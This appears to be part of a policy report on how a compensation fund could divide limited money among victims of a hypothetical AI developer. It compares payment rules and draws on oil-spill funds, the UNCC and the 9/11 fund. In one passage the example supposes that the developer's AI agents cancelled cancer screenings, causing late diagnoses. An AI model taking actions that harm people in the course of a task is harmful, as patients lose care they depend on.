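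| Average loss | Pro rata | Individuals first | First payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small claim, $3,000 | $300; $750 | $1,500; $3,000 | $1,540; $1,784 |
| Death, $500,000 | $50,000; $125,000 | $250,000; $500,000 | $14,900; $95,700 |
| Business, $1.1 million | $110,000; $275,000 | $0; $68,750 | $29,600; $208,000 |
| Government, $833 million | $83 million; $208 million | $0; $52 million | $22 million; $158 million |

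Pro rata payment treats every dollar of loss alike and avoids arguments about who deserves priority. But four-fifths of the money goes to businesses and governments. A family that has lost three weeks' income gets $300 when it most needs help, and then $45 a year. Sending those small sums is also wasteful. At $2 a transfer, ten annual payments to 10 million people would cost $200 million.

If the commission pays individuals first, they receive half their losses immediately and the full $40 billion by the seventh annual instalment. That leaves $10 billion for the other $160 billion of losses, or 6.25 per cent. This rule protects people who cannot absorb a loss, but it leaves small firms with little. A trader who files in her own name could recover everything, while a family company waits seven years for its first payment and recovers about 6 per cent of its losses. Paying individuals first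 also raises the payout on a false $3,000 claim from $750 to $3,000, so the commission would have to spend more on checking claims.

The first payment costs about $15 billion, three-quarters of the money available at the start. It helps small claimants quickly and still leaves businesses with 19 cents on the dollar. But bereaved families end up with less than they would under pro rata payment, because $1,500 is small compared with a loss of $500,000.

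That problem is easy to fix by giving each bereaved family $75,000 at the start instead of $1,500. The initial payments would then cost $16.5 billion, still within the first $20 billion. After ten years the average family would have about $152,600, the average small claimant $1,774 and the average business $201,000. This is probably the best of these options, as long as nobody's first payment exceeds their loss.

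### Whether governments should wait behind their citizens

Governments have sometimes agreed to be paid last after oil spills. The tanker Erika sank off Brittany in December 1999, and the international oil-pollution funds and the shipowner's insurer had at most about €185 million for the victims. The French state claimed €191 million and the oil company Total claimed €143 million. Both agreed to collect only after everyone else had been paid in full, according to the IOPC Funds' *Incidents Involving the 1992 Fund* (2003). If they had shared the money in proportion with the other claimants and won their full claims, everyone would have received about 36 cents on the euro.

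South Korea did more after the Hebei Spirit oil spill of 2007. Central and local government agencies agreed to defer claims of 611.7 billion won, about £350 million (IOPC Funds (2014)). The government also paid other claimants 100 per cent of their assessed losses, and recovered only half of that from the international fund at the time (IOPC Funds (2016)). These claimants therefore did not have to wait for the fund to work out how much it could pay.

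If all 60 governments in the example gave up their claims, everyone else would receive 33 cents on the dollar instead of 25. But France and South Korea were mostly helping their own people. A government that gave up an average claim alone would lose $208 million, while its citizens and businesses would gain less than $3 million, because the rest of the money would go to claimants in other countries. Few governments would volunteer, so the commission's founding treaty would have to impose the rule on all of them.

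Governments can usually borrow or raise taxes, so it is reasonable for them to wait for payment. This argument is weaker for a poor country that needs the money to reopen hospitals. The treaty could let low-income governments share in the fund and make only richer ones wait.

### Why businesses may refuse to come last

Businesses have $110 billion of the approved losses and can afford lawyers. A firm that expected a one-in-five chance of recovering half its loss in court would value its lawsuit at 10 cents on the dollar before legal costs. It would have little reason to accept 6.25 cents from the fund and wait seven years for the first payment.

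The businesses could also try to force the developer into bankruptcy. Under American law, a reorganization plan must give each creditor who rejects it at least as much as a liquidation would. If liquidation raised only the $20 billion available at the start, and victims were the only creditors, each would receive 10 cents on the dollar. A plan that paid individuals before businesses would therefore fail this test, while the first-payment rule would pass it.

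If all the governments agreed to wait, the fund could offer businesses 12 cents on the dollar, slightly more than they would get in a liquidation, to make up for paying them over ten years. That would cost $13.2 billion and leave enough to pay individuals 92 cents. The commission could also give each business an early payment of up to $10,000, which would cost at most $1 billion and could keep some small firms open.

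### Late claims and reserves

The UNCC accepted ordinary late claims only if war or civil disorder had caused the delay and the claimant had already tried to file. Wooldridge and Elias report that it rejected several thousand requests. The UNCC had separate rules for people injured by leftover mines and for detainees whom Iraq had held beyond the deadline. In March 2005 it approved 604 of these claims, nearly all for detainees who had died, worth $161.1 million in total (UNCC's *Governing Council of United Nations Compensation Commission Has Concluded Its Fifty-Fifth Session* (2005)).

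In the example case, unlike at the UNCC, late claims would take money from other victims. Suppose the agents cancelled cancer screenings, and patients who were diagnosed too late as a result later proved $10 billion of losses. If the fund paid everyone pro rata, each claimant's share would fall from 25 cents per dollar of loss to just under 24. If it paid individuals first, the late claims would take the entire $10 billion left for businesses and governments.

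A reserve would prevent early claimants from receiving much more than late ones. The oil-pollution fund kept one in the Erika case by paying 80 per cent of each assessed loss until April 2003, when it was confident it could pay 100 per cent. If the AI commission thought late claims might reach $20 billion, it could plan to pay 22.7 cents on the dollar and distribute any remainder at the end. Under pro rata payment, the average small claimant would have to wait to receive about $68.

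People who may become ill should be able to register before they have a loss to claim. More than 200,000 people have registered with the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF), almost twice as many as have filed claims. Early registration also preserves evidence. The VCF says claimants find it increasingly hard to prove or even remember where they were in 2001.

The reserve would have to last well beyond the developer's tenth instalment. More than two decades after the attacks, new claims to the VCF rose from an average of 700 a month in 2024 to 900 a month in 2025 (VCF, 2026).
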